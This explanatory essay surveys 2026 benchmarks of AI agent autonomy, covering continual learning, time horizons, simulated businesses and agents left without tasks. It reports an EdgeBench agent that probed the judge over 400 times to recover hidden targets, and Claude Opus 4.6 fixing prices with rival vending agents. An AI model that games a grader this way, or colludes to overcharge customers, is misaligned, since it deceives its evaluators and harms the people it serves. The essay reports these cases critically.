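Motor control does not explain every failure, however. Robots' Last Exam, another benchmark from November 2026, tests whole workflows, such as preparing a drink in a simulated café. *AI vẫn bất lực khi điều khiển robot*, a report from the Vietnamese news site Kiến Thức, gives results for nine models in two setups. When the models controlled a simulated robot body, none of them finished any of the 16 workflows. When they controlled free-floating grippers without arms, Claude Fable 5.2 finished five, and no other model finished more than two. Fable 5.2 did better on short, separate tasks with a prepared starting position, completing 46 of 80. Keeping track of a long job therefore seems to be difficult in itself, and an agent with several needs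 would face the same difficulty.

Speed also matters for autonomy. A mouse that paused for seconds on hearing a cat would not survive. Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* reports that Astra stops for seconds at a time to think about its next movement. In the same article, the Princeton researcher Zeyu Shen objects that it does not react quickly enough to sudden changes.

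### What a test of several needs would require

Neither Animal-AI nor AA-Robotics-Sim puts several needs in competition. The health level in Animal-AI works somewhat like hunger, but it is a single need, and each round has a time limit. Each scene in AA-Robotics-Sim has one goal and starts from the same copy of the files, so nothing that happens in one scored scene can affect the next.

A longer version could keep a simulated robot running for several days without instructions. The robot would need at least three internal levels that change at different speeds, such as motor temperature over minutes, battery charge over hours and gripper pad wear over days. The charger and the spare pads should be in different rooms, so that the robot cannot attend to everything at once. A library of skills like HomeBody's would prevent a weak grip from deciding the result. The simulation would also have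 to keep running while the model thinks.

The simplest score would be the share of time that all three levels stay within their limits. A robot following a fixed timetable could score well, so the designers would have to change something partway through, for example by moving the charger on the third day, so that the robot has to search for it and remember the new place. They should also interrupt the robot and record whether it goes back to what it was doing. Animal-AI already includes a random player and a hand-written rule for comparison, and this test would need both. If a rule that always attends to the most urgent level did as well as the model, the model's score would not be evidence of flexible autonomy.

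Cost is one obstacle. Robocurve's improved set-up used $12.72 of AI processing per attempt, or about $3 per minute of work. At that rate, a robot running continuously would cost about $4,600 a day, and ten five-day runs would cost about $230,000 per model.

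## Tests of learning from experience over hours and days

If a robot's charger moves on the third day, the robot has to store the new location to find the charger on the fourth. An agent built on a language model can store it in four places. Its developers can train the model further, which changes the weights. The location can stay in the context window, the text that the model can take in at once. The agent can write a note saying that the charger is now in the laundry room. It can also write a program that plans the new route, and run it whenever the battery is low.

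| Where the lesson is | How long it lasts | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Until later training overwrites it | New lessons damage old ones, or the network loses its ability to learn |
| Context window | Until the window fills up | The harness deletes or summarises old text, and details disappear |
| Notes and files | As long as the file exists | The agent records the wrong things, or trusts a note that is out of date |
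| Programs | As long as the file exists | The program applies a rule that no longer holds, or one that only ever exploited a quirk |

A fruit fly learns by altering the connections between its neurons, which is closest to changing an AI agent's weights. Developers usually freeze those weights, so the agent has to rely on the other three.

### Forgetting and loss of plasticity

Training a network on new material often ruins what it learned before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Loss of plasticity is a different problem, in which a network gets worse at learning anything new after a long series of tasks.

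Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated the second problem in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, using ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They made a long series of small tasks from pairs of its 1,000 categories, such as telling cats from houses. A network trained on one pair, was tested on new pictures from both categories, and moved on to the next pair. The tasks did not get harder, so a falling score meant the network was learning less well. The networks got up to 88% right on early tasks, but by the 2,000th task they did little better than a linear network, a much simpler kind, and some did worse.

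The same thing happened to a simulated ant that learned to walk by reinforcement learning. Its performance improved for about 3 million time steps and then collapsed. After 20 million, it failed every attempt, although its surroundings had not changed. Dohare and colleagues largely fixed the problem by resetting a tiny share of the network's least-used units to random values at each step.

These networks were small, and Dohare and colleagues considered a systematic study of large language models too expensive. Later work on language models has dealt mostly with forgetting. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (2026), O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues trained a small open model on 20 invented facts, one after another, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. After the last fact, they asked about the first 19. The model answered 1% of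 the questions correctly when its training had repeated each fact in the same words, and 46% when its training had included 24 varied examples of each fact.

Whether a model remembered an early fact depended on how the researchers taught the later facts, and hardly at all on how they had taught the early one. Forgetting was incomplete. In 54 cases, the model trained on repeated statements failed every question about a fact but typically kept 69% of the extra probability that training had given to the sentence stating that fact.

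Han, Song and Park (2026) traced much of the forgetting to the weights that score each possible next word or piece of a word in *A Deafening Silence*. The damage mainly affects words that rarely appear in the new text. A small change to the training procedure removed 39.4% to 67.9% of the forgetting in models with up to 12 billion weights.

Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026) reached a more optimistic result in *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*. They continued training six open models on web pages collected after each model's original training data ended. Five of the six improved on questions about later news, and five improved on questions about earlier news. Despite these average gains, some answers got worse. On true-or-false questions about earlier events, one model went from wrong to right on 26.0% of the questions and from right to wrong on 9.3%.

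Öncel and colleagues attribute the better recall of earlier events mainly to repetition, because 60–70% of the web addresses in the new data had already appeared in an earlier collection. This makes the result less relevant to an agent that learns from its own experience, because the agent would need to store its old experiences and train on them again to get the same protection against forgetting.

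Companies might not let a model's weights change after release even if forgetting were completely solved. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that a released model accumulates test results, security reviews and approvals that apply only to one exact set of weights, so changing the weights means redoing that work. Companies therefore have a practical reason to keep learning and acting separate, which Dupoux and colleagues criticize them for doing.

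### Context and notes

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze et al., 2026) tested how well agents with frozen weights improve over a series of related problems. In one series, an agent answers 40 questions about a database of product reviews. The tables have cryptic names, and some prices are stored in cents and others in dollars. The agent scores higher if it needs fewer queries to find an answer, so remembering these quirks helps. Halfway through, the table names and formats change, and some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

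Asawa and colleagues ran each system with and without its memory of earlier problems, and measured

gain = (score with memory − score without) / (maximum score − score without)

Gain is the share of the possible improvement that an agent achieves with memory, so one that scores 40 out of 100 without memory and 55 with it has a gain of 15/60, or 25%. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the whole record in its context window, averaged 25.4% across six fields. With notes instead of the full record, its gain was 18.2%, and GPT-5.4's gain fell from 20.1% to 7.8%. Dedicated memory is not always worse, as one automatic memory system reached 20.2%, matching GPT-5.4 with the full record. Agents often held on to early mistaken beliefs even after feedback showed that their answers were wrong.

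An agent cannot keep a full record in its context window for long, because the window fills up. OpenAI acknowledges that each summary of old text can leave out details such as why a fix failed. Since September, its coding agent Codex has had an experimental feature that lets GPT-6 Astra keep notes from one window to the next and search earlier windows.

Models have recently got better at using notes, but Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (July 2026) found that three leading models did not improve when they played Earthborne Rangers, an obscure card-based game, 30 times in a row, even though they could take notes. An expert reached about 20 of the 21 objectives. The models fell far short, partly because they kept making the same tactical mistakes. Advice written by an experienced player helped them reach only 2 to 3.5 more objectives, although a more detailed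 guide that Epoch AI wrote later helped more.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* compares agents that had ten playthroughs with agents that had only two. It reports that in July the extra practice did not help, or even lowered the score. By October, it raised the score by 5 objectives for Claude Opus 5.5 in one setting and by between 2 and 3 for other leading models. Outside auditors had found that the agents' notes contained contradictions and were full of irrelevant anecdotes. Epoch AI declined to force the agents to tidy their notes, because it regards organising them as part of the ability it wants to measure.

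GPT-6 Astra's scores jumped because it found a way to exploit one powerful card. Earlier models had used the card without discovering its potential, and the best human player had found the same trick. Epoch AI has since banned the card because it wants to measure broader learning than the discovery of "one weird trick".

### EdgeBench: twelve hours on one task

*EdgeBench* (Zhu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on single long tasks, whereas Continual Learning Bench and the board game divide experience into separate rounds. ByteDance, the Chinese technology company, released the benchmark in July. Its 134 tasks include designing a processor, routing vehicles, proving theorems and playing the dungeon game NetHack. For tasks where ByteDance's team recorded human experts' effort, the average was 57 hours.

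Each agent works for at least 12 hours. It can run its own tests in its workspace, and it can submit its work to a separate judge, which returns a score or a diagnosis without revealing the answers. Zhu and colleagues plot the best score so far against time. The model's weights never change, so anything the agent learns is stored in its context window or its files.

Individual tasks produce jagged curves, with long plateaus and sudden jumps. Averaged over all the tasks, they become smooth and closely follow

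S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

Here S(t) is the score after t hours, S_max is the ceiling that the curve approaches, t_mid is the time it takes to reach half the ceiling, and β sets how steeply the score rises. Rounded values chosen for illustration, a ceiling of 55, a midpoint of 0.8 hours and β = 1, come close to Claude Opus 4.8's published averages:

| Hours | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
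| Opus 4.8 | 39.0 | 45.7 | 48.1 | 49.8 | 50.9 | 51.3 |
| Formula | 39.3 | 45.8 | 48.5 | 50.0 | 50.9 | 51.6 |

The formula also fits runs of up to 72 hours on a smaller set of tasks. When Zhu and colleagues fitted it to only the first 6.5 hours, it predicted the rest of the 12 hours to within about one point.

The proposed explanation is that each point an agent wins makes related points easier to win. A working program, for example, makes the next bug easier to find. If x is the share of attainable points already won, the rate of progress is proportional to x(1 − x), because the agent needs both points to build on and points left to win. Progress is therefore fastest at x = 0.5, where the product is 0.25, and slower at x = 0.9, where it is 0.09. The theory also assumes that progress depends on the logarithm of time, so going from one hour to two counts as much as going from six to twelve.

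But the shape of the curve is poor evidence of learning. The best result of someone who draws lottery tickets for 12 hours also rises quickly and then levels off. Zhu and colleagues tried a curve of the type that independent retries produce, and its typical error was 0.404 points, compared with 0.390 for their own formula. They accept that the data cannot separate the most similar curves. The formula is also less reliable for single tasks. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) found that in 53 of 252 pairings of a task and a model, growth between the second and fourth hours was inconsistent with the slope typical of that kind of task.

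A better test compared one continuous run with repeated fresh starts. On 17 tasks, Opus 4.8 either worked for 12 hours without a break or made six separate two-hour attempts, of which only the best counted. The continuous runs scored 43.0 points and the fresh starts 36.1, so retrying does not account for the whole rise. But the continuous agent kept its unfinished work as well as its experience, and the 6.9-point difference reflects both advantages.

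### Does learning speed double every three months?

To compare generations of models, Zhu and colleagues chose 18 tasks on which all the models started with similarly low scores, averaging about 7 points. They define learning speed as the average gain in score over two hours. Learning speed rose about eightfold in the 221 days between GPT-5-Codex (September 2025) and GPT-5.5 (April 2026).

That pair of models alone would imply that learning speed doubles every 74 days. The published figure of roughly three months comes from fitting a straight line to the logarithm of learning speed, using the two best models at each release date. Later models also turned a larger share of their submissions into improvements, so their faster learning did not come only from submitting more often.

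Two models with similar first scores may differ in what they know. If one already knows the methods that would fix its mistakes, it will gain more in two hours without being better at learning, so part of the trend may reflect better training before release. The trend cannot continue for long on these tasks because a score cannot exceed 100. The comparison includes no model from the second half of 2026. The board-game results, which use a different measure, suggest that agents kept getting better at learning from their own notes into the autumn.

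Agents also learned things the designers did not intend. While the benchmark was in development, one agent submitted more than 400 answers to a fluid-dynamics task and used the reported errors to work out the hidden targets. It then scored a perfect 1.000 with a table of answers, whereas the best submission based on physics scored 0.165. ByteDance revised or removed the tasks in which it found such problems. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which reused the public tasks, still left out a few that were faulty or that agents could cheat on.

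### One run, from 42.8 to 67.0

In one EdgeBench task, an agent has to recreate the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves, which are ripples in space, in this case from two merging black holes. The agent starts with raw measurements from two detectors in the United States, at Hanford and Livingston. The judge scores five results: the wave recorded by each detector (15% each), a chart of its frequencies over time for each detector (20% each), and the speed and separation of the black holes (30%).

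GPT-5.5, running in Codex without internet access, submitted 224 answers in 12 hours. Only 27 of them raised its best score by at least 0.1 points.

| Time | Best score | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 42.8, then 47.1 | Built a working analysis, then replaced a noisy estimate of the wave's frequency |
| Hours 1–4 | 52.3 | Centred the analysis on the moment of the merger |
| Hours 4–5 | 59.7 | Calibrated its model of the black holes |
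| Hours 5–11.5 | 66.9 | Aligned the Hanford wave |
| Hour 12 | 67.0 | Made small final corrections |

The total score rose most after the judge's feedback directed the agent to the speed and separation of the black holes, the result with the largest weight. The agent stopped changing the whole analysis and worked on that part. Its score there rose from 64.2 to 89.0, which, at a weight of 30%, raised the total by 7.4 points. Improving the score for the Hanford wave from about 47 to 95 then added another 7 points.

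This is adaptation within a run, since the agent used earlier failures to decide what to try next. It is less clear how much of it would be useful elsewhere. Zhu and colleagues say that much of the score came from calibration and parameter search, which did not produce the kind of coherent analysis a specialist would build. The frequency charts were still at 42.7 and 44.7 at the end. GPT-5.5 had probably also learned the published result in training, since the detection is famous.

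### Do notes count as learning?

A critic can say that none of these agents learned anything, because their weights did not change. An agent that reads the charger's location from a file is more like a person following a map than a person who knows the house, and if someone deletes the file, the agent knows no more than it did on its first day.

One reply is that any lasting change in behaviour through experience counts as adaptation, wherever the agent stores it. Deleting the file shows where the memory was, but it doesn't show that the agent never learned, just as damaging the connections that hold a fly's memory wouldn't show that the fly never learned. Text can even be a better place than weights to store facts. O'Neill and colleagues found that when they put an invented fact in the prompt, the original model answered 91% of questions acceptably under lenient marking, well above its score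 after learning a series of facts in its weights.

The reply is convincing for facts, but less so for skills, which are harder to write down. In July, models given an experienced player's advice still played Earthborne Rangers far worse than an expert.

Removing the notes would not settle the dispute by itself, because a frozen model with an empty context window and no files is simply a new copy. The experiment also has to change the environment and include an agent that learns in its weights. After the 12-hour run on the first gravitational wave, researchers could give a different wave to four agents:

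- a new copy with nothing from the first run
- a new copy with only the notes
- a new copy with only the programs
- a copy whose developers had trained its weights on the first run, with no files

If the notes helped with only the first wave, the agent had mostly stored answers. If they helped with both, it had learned something general about analysing such signals. The copy with only the programs would show how much of the 6.9-point advantage of continuous work came from keeping unfinished work. If the copy with new weights did better than the one with notes, the critic would be right that notes miss part of what learning can do.

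Continual Learning Bench gives limited evidence on whether what an agent learns stays useful when its environment changes. Asawa and colleagues measured the gain on the first problem after each change, before the agent had any feedback on the new version. Sonnet 4.6 with notes carried over the most, although it adapted less well to what was new. GPT-5.4 with the full record carried over almost nothing. For at least one model, notes were useful beyond the situation in which it wrote them. But each series had at most tens of problems, and they did not test any agent that learns by changing its weights.

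## Tests of several goals over long periods

Each agent in EdgeBench worked for at least 12 hours, but on a single task. An agent could finish very long tasks and still be bad at handling several goals at once, which a mouse has to do. People often measure an AI system's autonomy by the length of the tasks it can finish, which doesn't test this ability.

### How METR computes a time horizon

The best-known measure of this kind is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, Ziegler and colleagues, 2025) defines it as the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The paper puts the horizon of OpenAI's o3, then a leading model, at about 110 minutes.

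According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group pays skilled professionals to attempt most of its tasks, which are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the length of each task. An AI agent then makes six attempts at every task. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the last step, a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write this curve is

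chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the agent's time horizon, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For an agent with a horizon of 2 hours and b = 1, the chance of success is 80% on a 30-minute task, 50% on a 2-hour task and 20% on an 8-hour task. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which for this agent would be 30 minutes.

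The time horizon measures how difficult a task is for people, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a 2-hour horizon may consistently succeed on some 2-hour tasks and consistently fail on others, rather than having an even chance on each. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

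### Horizons too long to measure

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, at 12 hours. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* that the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR can put an upper limit on a model's ability only if the model fails some tasks, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. Since May, when it added an early measurement of Claude Mythos Preview, METR has warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.

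Another weakness of the long tasks is that most of their human completion times are estimates. When METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks in January, it acknowledged that it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated the horizons to allow for such uncertainty. The trend is better established than any single value, because the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, while the horizons themselves rose by 28% to 47% when the calculation included people's failed attempts.

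The same proportional increase in an AI system's time horizon can represent different amounts of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

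METR published a new version in November, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but the models did worse at work that takes judgement. When METR asked the models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful.

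Figures from OpenAI also suggest that horizons overstate what agents can do in ordinary work. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. If these tasks resembled METR's, a model with a 12-hour horizon would complete more than half of the tasks in both groups. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

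### One long task and several goals

METR's definition of a task helps to explain why having a long time horizon differs from handling several goals. METR does not count 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a 1,000-hour task, because 1,000 people, or 1,000 copies of a model, could divide them up. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each repair reveals new problems and the agent has to remember what it has already tried.

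A mouse also has to meet all its needs itself, because it has only one body. But its needs conflict, whereas the repairs to a faulty system all serve the same goal.

METR's tasks are also self-contained, and a computer can check whether the agent has succeeded. Lee observes that at work, tasks often depend on other tasks, people may not know what needs doing, and goals may change during a project. Finishing a 12-hour task does not show that an agent would notice if something else became more urgent partway through.

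### A business for a simulated year

An agent running a business has to keep goods in stock, set prices, pay its bills and deal with customers at the same time, and these tasks compete for the same money.

Vending-Bench 2, from the company Andon Labs, gives an agent $500 and a simulated vending machine business to run for a year. The agent negotiates with suppliers, some of them dishonest, and deals with daily fees, late deliveries and demands for refunds. Its score is the money it has at the end, averaged over five runs. Epoch AI, which republishes the results, reports Andon Labs' estimate that a strong human strategy could make about $63,000 in the year. Epoch AI says that even the top models make only a small fraction of that.

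*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) aims to test agents on decisions whose effects take longer to appear than in the vending business, where sales drop the day after an agent sets a price too high. The agent runs a start-up for a simulated year with $200,000 and a fixed staff. It chooses contracts, assigns employees to them and pays salaries every month. A client's trust grows with each contract the agent completes, which can cut the work on that client's later contracts by up to half. But each completed contract also slightly lowers the trust of all the other clients.

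About a third of the contracts come from dishonest clients. After the agent accepts one of these, the work increases until the deadline is almost impossible to meet, and missing it costs 35% of the advertised fee. The agent has to work out from its own failures which clients are dishonest. It sees only its last 20 turns, out of hundreds, so it has to record what it has learned in a notes file.

He and colleagues ran 12 models three times each. Only three reliably finished with more than the starting $200,000. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $1.27 million, GLM-5 $1.21 million, and GPT-5.4 more than $1 million. Seven of the other nine lost money on average.

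### How the agents failed

Dishonest clients caused 47% of the bankruptcies in YC-Bench. These clients offer high fees, so an agent that picks the best-paid work will often choose them. Half the models accepted a larger share of dishonest contracts than they would have by choosing at random. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent's notes never mentioned clients to avoid. Agents also gave work to employees who were bad at it, or took on so many contracts at once that they missed the deadlines.

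How much an agent used its notes was the best predictor of its success. But a stronger model may both write better notes and make better decisions, so the notes may not have caused the success. He and colleagues could test this by giving a weak model a list of the dishonest clients and measuring how much more it earns.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RetailBench*, examined failures more closely in a simulated supermarket with 96 products, using real sales records to model demand. An agent starts with 30,000 in cash and pays 600 a day in rent for up to 180 days. For each of seven models, they report the best run among the agent designs they tried:

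| Model | Days in business | Final net worth |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 180 | 24,351 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 180 | 10,121 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 130 | 792 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 73 | −398 |
| Qwen3.5 | 71 | 1,183 |
| GLM-5.1 | 60 | −2,134 |
| Grok-4.3 | 58 | 828 |
| Fixed rules with hidden information | 180 | 131,510 |

Every model finished with less than it started with. An owner who only paid the rent would last 50 days, and Grok-4.3 and GLM-5.1 barely improved on that. The fixed rules did far better, but the comparison is unequal because they had access to information the models lacked.

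Many agents acted on incomplete evidence. Zhang and colleagues listed what an agent should check before it changes a price or places an order, such as demand, stock and supplier conditions. GPT-5.5 checked everything essential before 97% of these actions, and Grok-4.3 never did. Agents could get all of this information by asking for it.

GPT-5.5 gathered evidence but still lost money. Agents tended to rely on the most visible information, such as a supplier's price. The quality of the supplier's goods became clear only later, through returns and customer reviews. Customers returned 6.5% of what GPT-5.5 sold, compared with 2.0% under the fixed rules.

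The agents also had no consistent policy over time. They lost track of important products and often did not check how earlier decisions had turned out. This resembles the difficulty of pursuing goals at different time scales. Today's prices and an order due next week both matter, and an agent that attends only to today will keep running into problems it created.

*E-Commerce Bench* (Fan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent runs up to four online shops for a year, starting with ¥100,000. Each working day has 600 simulated minutes, and most actions take time. Checking the bank balance takes 10 minutes, for example, and sending a message to suppliers takes 30. Gathering information therefore leaves the agent less time for other work, just as an animal that stops feeding to look around has less time to eat.

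The models were poor at learning from repeated dealings. Fan and colleagues examined 8,647 cases in which an agent bought an item again from the same honest supplier. For 16 of the 18 models, they found no clear sign that the agent bargained the price down as the year went on. Qwen3.8-Max-Preview learned the most. It was made by Alibaba's Qwen team, which also built the benchmark. Four of the models went bankrupt in some runs.

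### What a bank balance hides

All four simulations rank agents mainly by money, or by money and survival, which can hide how an agent does business. In E-Commerce Bench, GPT-5.6 Sol earned the most, ending the year with ¥1,431,425, but ranked 16th of 18 at avoiding fraudulent suppliers. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked first at both bargaining and avoiding fraud, but made a middling profit.

Fraud costs the agent money, so its final balance reflects some of the damage, but the balance does not measure harm to others. For example, Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 fixed prices in a version of Vending-Bench where several agents run competing machines. It persuaded its rivals to charge the same prices.

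A made-up example shows why the score cannot detect this. An agent buys 1,000 cans at $1 each and sells them at $2 each, so it makes a $1,000 profit.

- If it finds a supplier that charges 65 cents, it makes 1,000 × $1.35 = $1,350.
- If it agrees with its rivals to charge $2.50 and sells 900 cans, it makes 900 × $1.50 = $1,350.

The two agents get the same score, although one found a better deal and the other overcharged its customers. A human shopkeeper would usually weigh profit against the law and the goodwill of customers. The designers could subtract a fine for price-fixing, but they would be deciding in advance how to weigh profit against fair dealing, as the designer of the can-collecting robot did for cans and battery charge.

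The price-fixing does not prove that Opus 4.6 cannot balance profit against fairness. Its instructions in the benchmark were to make as much money as possible, and it may have treated the exercise as a game. Andon Labs also lets AI agents run real shops with human customers and suppliers.

These simulations also do not test whether an agent chooses among goals of its own. The designers chose the goal of making money, and stock, staff and trust matter because they lead to it. The results are evidence about one part of flexible autonomy, the ability to keep attending to long-term concerns while dealing with urgent ones. The agents needed this ability to do well, and most did badly.

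### Keeping quantities within bounds

When a test scores an agent by money, more money always improves the score, whereas under Keramati and Gutkin's homeostatic reward, food beyond the set point lowers the agent's reward. To balance such needs, an agent has to keep each quantity near its target instead of accumulating as much as it can.

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and colleagues (2025) tested language models by describing a situation in text and letting the model choose, step after step, how much to take. In one test, the model had to keep one quantity near a target, and in another it had to do this for two quantities at once. Other tests used a resource that regrows, where taking too much leaves less for later, and two goods with diminishing returns, where a balance is better than a lot of one and little of the other.

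The models often did well at first, and in some runs they did well to the end. In others, after a period of success, they began to ignore the target and take more and more. When there were two quantities, they tended to concentrate on one and neglect the other. Once these failures began, the models usually did not recover.

Pihlakas and colleagues compare this behaviour to the runaway optimiser, a hypothetical machine in AI safety writing that pursues one quantity without limit. They argue that the models had not simply become confused, because confused models would make errors in every direction, and these errors leaned towards maximising a single quantity. The models' early successes also make it unlikely that they misunderstood the task.

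Another possible explanation is that the model is continuing a pattern in its own earlier choices. A language model predicts text, and after many steps its input includes a long record of those choices. If they happen to rise a few times in a row, the model may continue the pattern without any tendency to maximise. Deleting the record halfway through a run, while leaving the levels as they are, could separate the explanations. A model that was only continuing a pattern should go back to balancing, while one with a bias towards maximising should drift again.

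The results apply to 2025 language models in deliberately simple settings, and newer models may do better. The tests still reveal a weakness that a business simulation would miss, because such a simulation rewards an agent for always pursuing more money. The experimenters set the targets, so the tests do not concern an agent's own needs, but an agent that cannot balance two quantities it is given would also struggle to balance two of its own.

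### Stopping before the work is done

Some agents go on after they have enough, and others stop too soon. Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Push Your Agent*, study what they call quantitative goal persistence, which means continuing until an outside check confirms that the agent has completed a required number of different items. An agent with this goal succeeds only if

number of different valid items ≥ N

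so submitting the same item twice does not help, and neither does announcing that the job is finished.

In Cai and colleagues' main experiment, an agent searches a software project's files for items that fit a description, such as files that contain certain keywords. The 36 tasks have targets of 10, 25, 50 or 100 items. The researchers kept the individual items fairly easy so that failures would mostly reflect a lack of persistence rather than skill.

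Agents performed poorly on these tasks. GPT-5.4 succeeded on 30.6% of them with one common way of running the agent and 16.7% with another, where about two-thirds of its submissions were duplicates. Many agents that could find 10 items never found 50 or 100. Preventing the agent from stopping early was not enough, because an agent that has lost track of what it has submitted can use up its remaining steps on repeats.

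Cai and colleagues then added software that records every submission, filters out duplicates, directs the search to pages the agent has not yet seen and stops it from finishing early. This raised the success rate of all three models they tested to between 69% and 78%, without any change to the models themselves. In a second set of tasks, which required small pieces of work such as correcting a data record, agents reached the target 25% to 50% of the time with such software and never without it.

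Commercial coding agents did better without this help, but also struggled with the largest targets. Claude Code, running Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's Codex, running GPT-5.4, completed many of the tasks with 50 items, but only 3 of 9 tasks in each condition with 100 items.

In the main experiment, the limit on steps may explain some of the difficulty of finding 100 items. An agent had 30 steps to find 10 items, or 3 per item, but 180 steps to find 100, or 1.8 per item. Even the agents with the added software sometimes ran out of steps on the largest tasks. Giving every target the same number of steps per item would make it easier to tell a loss of persistence from a lack of steps.

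An agent that cannot keep to one goal for 100 items is unlikely to manage several goals for a week. But persistence could also be a fault, as it would be in a mouse that kept eating when a cat arrived. Interrupting the agent at item 60 with an urgent, unrelated job would show whether it resumes at item 61 and how many items it resubmits.

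## What agents do when given no task

The agents in the simulated businesses tried to make money because someone had told them to. A few researchers have instead run an agent without a task and recorded what it did.

### Agents with only text to work on

Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six language models as agents, three times each, for ten cycles per run. At the end of each cycle, the agent wrote a note to itself, and the software restarted it with that note and its full history. The agent could store and search memories and message a human operator, who normally wrote only in reply. It could not run programs. Its instructions included the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want."

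Szeider sorted the 18 runs into three patterns. Some agents carried out projects, some ran experiments on their own thinking, and some wrote philosophy about their own nature.

| Model | Projects | Experiments on itself | Philosophy about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| o3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

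One o3 agent studied how ants find food and designed an algorithm in which simulated ants also leave trails that repel other ants. It wrote a program to test the idea but could not run it, so it worked through the steps in its reasoning and found four bugs. A Gemini agent predicted what it would do first in the next cycle, did something else, and then revised the experiment to predict only the type of action.

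The set-up partly explains why some models behaved consistently. Szeider set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, at or near zero, so similar runs are unsurprising. However, Grok 4 produced all three patterns even at a temperature of zero. The instructions also described the agent as "designed for continuous exploration", and an agent with only its own notes and one person to talk to has little to explore except ideas and itself. Szeider attributes the behaviour to the human writing in the models' training data and does not take it as evidence of self-awareness.

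*AI Agents (or Humans) in Goal-Directed and Goalless Environments*, by the software engineer changkun, describes a less formal experiment with Claude and OpenAI's Codex. Each agent started with an empty computer and had 42 rounds to do whatever it chose. Every time changkun restarted from scratch, Claude built Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die by simple rules, and Codex built a to-do app. Claude sometimes used a different programming language but kept the same theme. By the end, both programs were too disordered to maintain.

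According to changkun, this shows that a model with nothing to respond to does whatever its training made most likely. Without a guideline, Claude kept adding shallow features to its simulation. When changkun suggested spending about 80% of its effort on improving existing work and 20% on trying new things, it went deeper into the mathematics of such simulations.

### Thirteen agents on an island

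In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues at MIT (2026) gave each of 13 agents a simulated body and left it alone on a simulated island for 30 hours. The agents, all nicknamed Eko, ran on Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7. The island had platforms of various heights, including a tall column called the Spire, as well as twelve cubes, a rock and a ring. Each agent received the position, size and colour of everything around it as text. It could walk, jump, stop, and pick up, place and throw objects.

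Every hour, the software cleared the conversation and restored the island to its original state, but kept the agent's files. These included a log of events and a file of knowledge and techniques, which the software inserted into the agent's instructions at the start of each hour.

The instructions mentioned no goal, score or activity, but they called the agent "a being living in your world". A file named SOUL.md described it as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. Whenever the agent ended its turn, the software replied: "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do."

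Agent 9 tried to reach the top of the Spire in the first hour and failed. In the second hour, it carried the rock to a neighbouring platform, stacked two cubes on it, climbed up and jumped across. It then noticed that throwing the rock hard produced new cubes, and threw it several more times to check. It spent most of the fourth hour spelling its name with 31 cubes. In the fifth, it accidentally threw the ring into the sea and built a heart of blocks as a memorial. Later it used the ring as a basketball hoop and bowled the rock at ten cubes. From the fifteenth hour on, it mostly laid patterns on the ground, a new one each hour.

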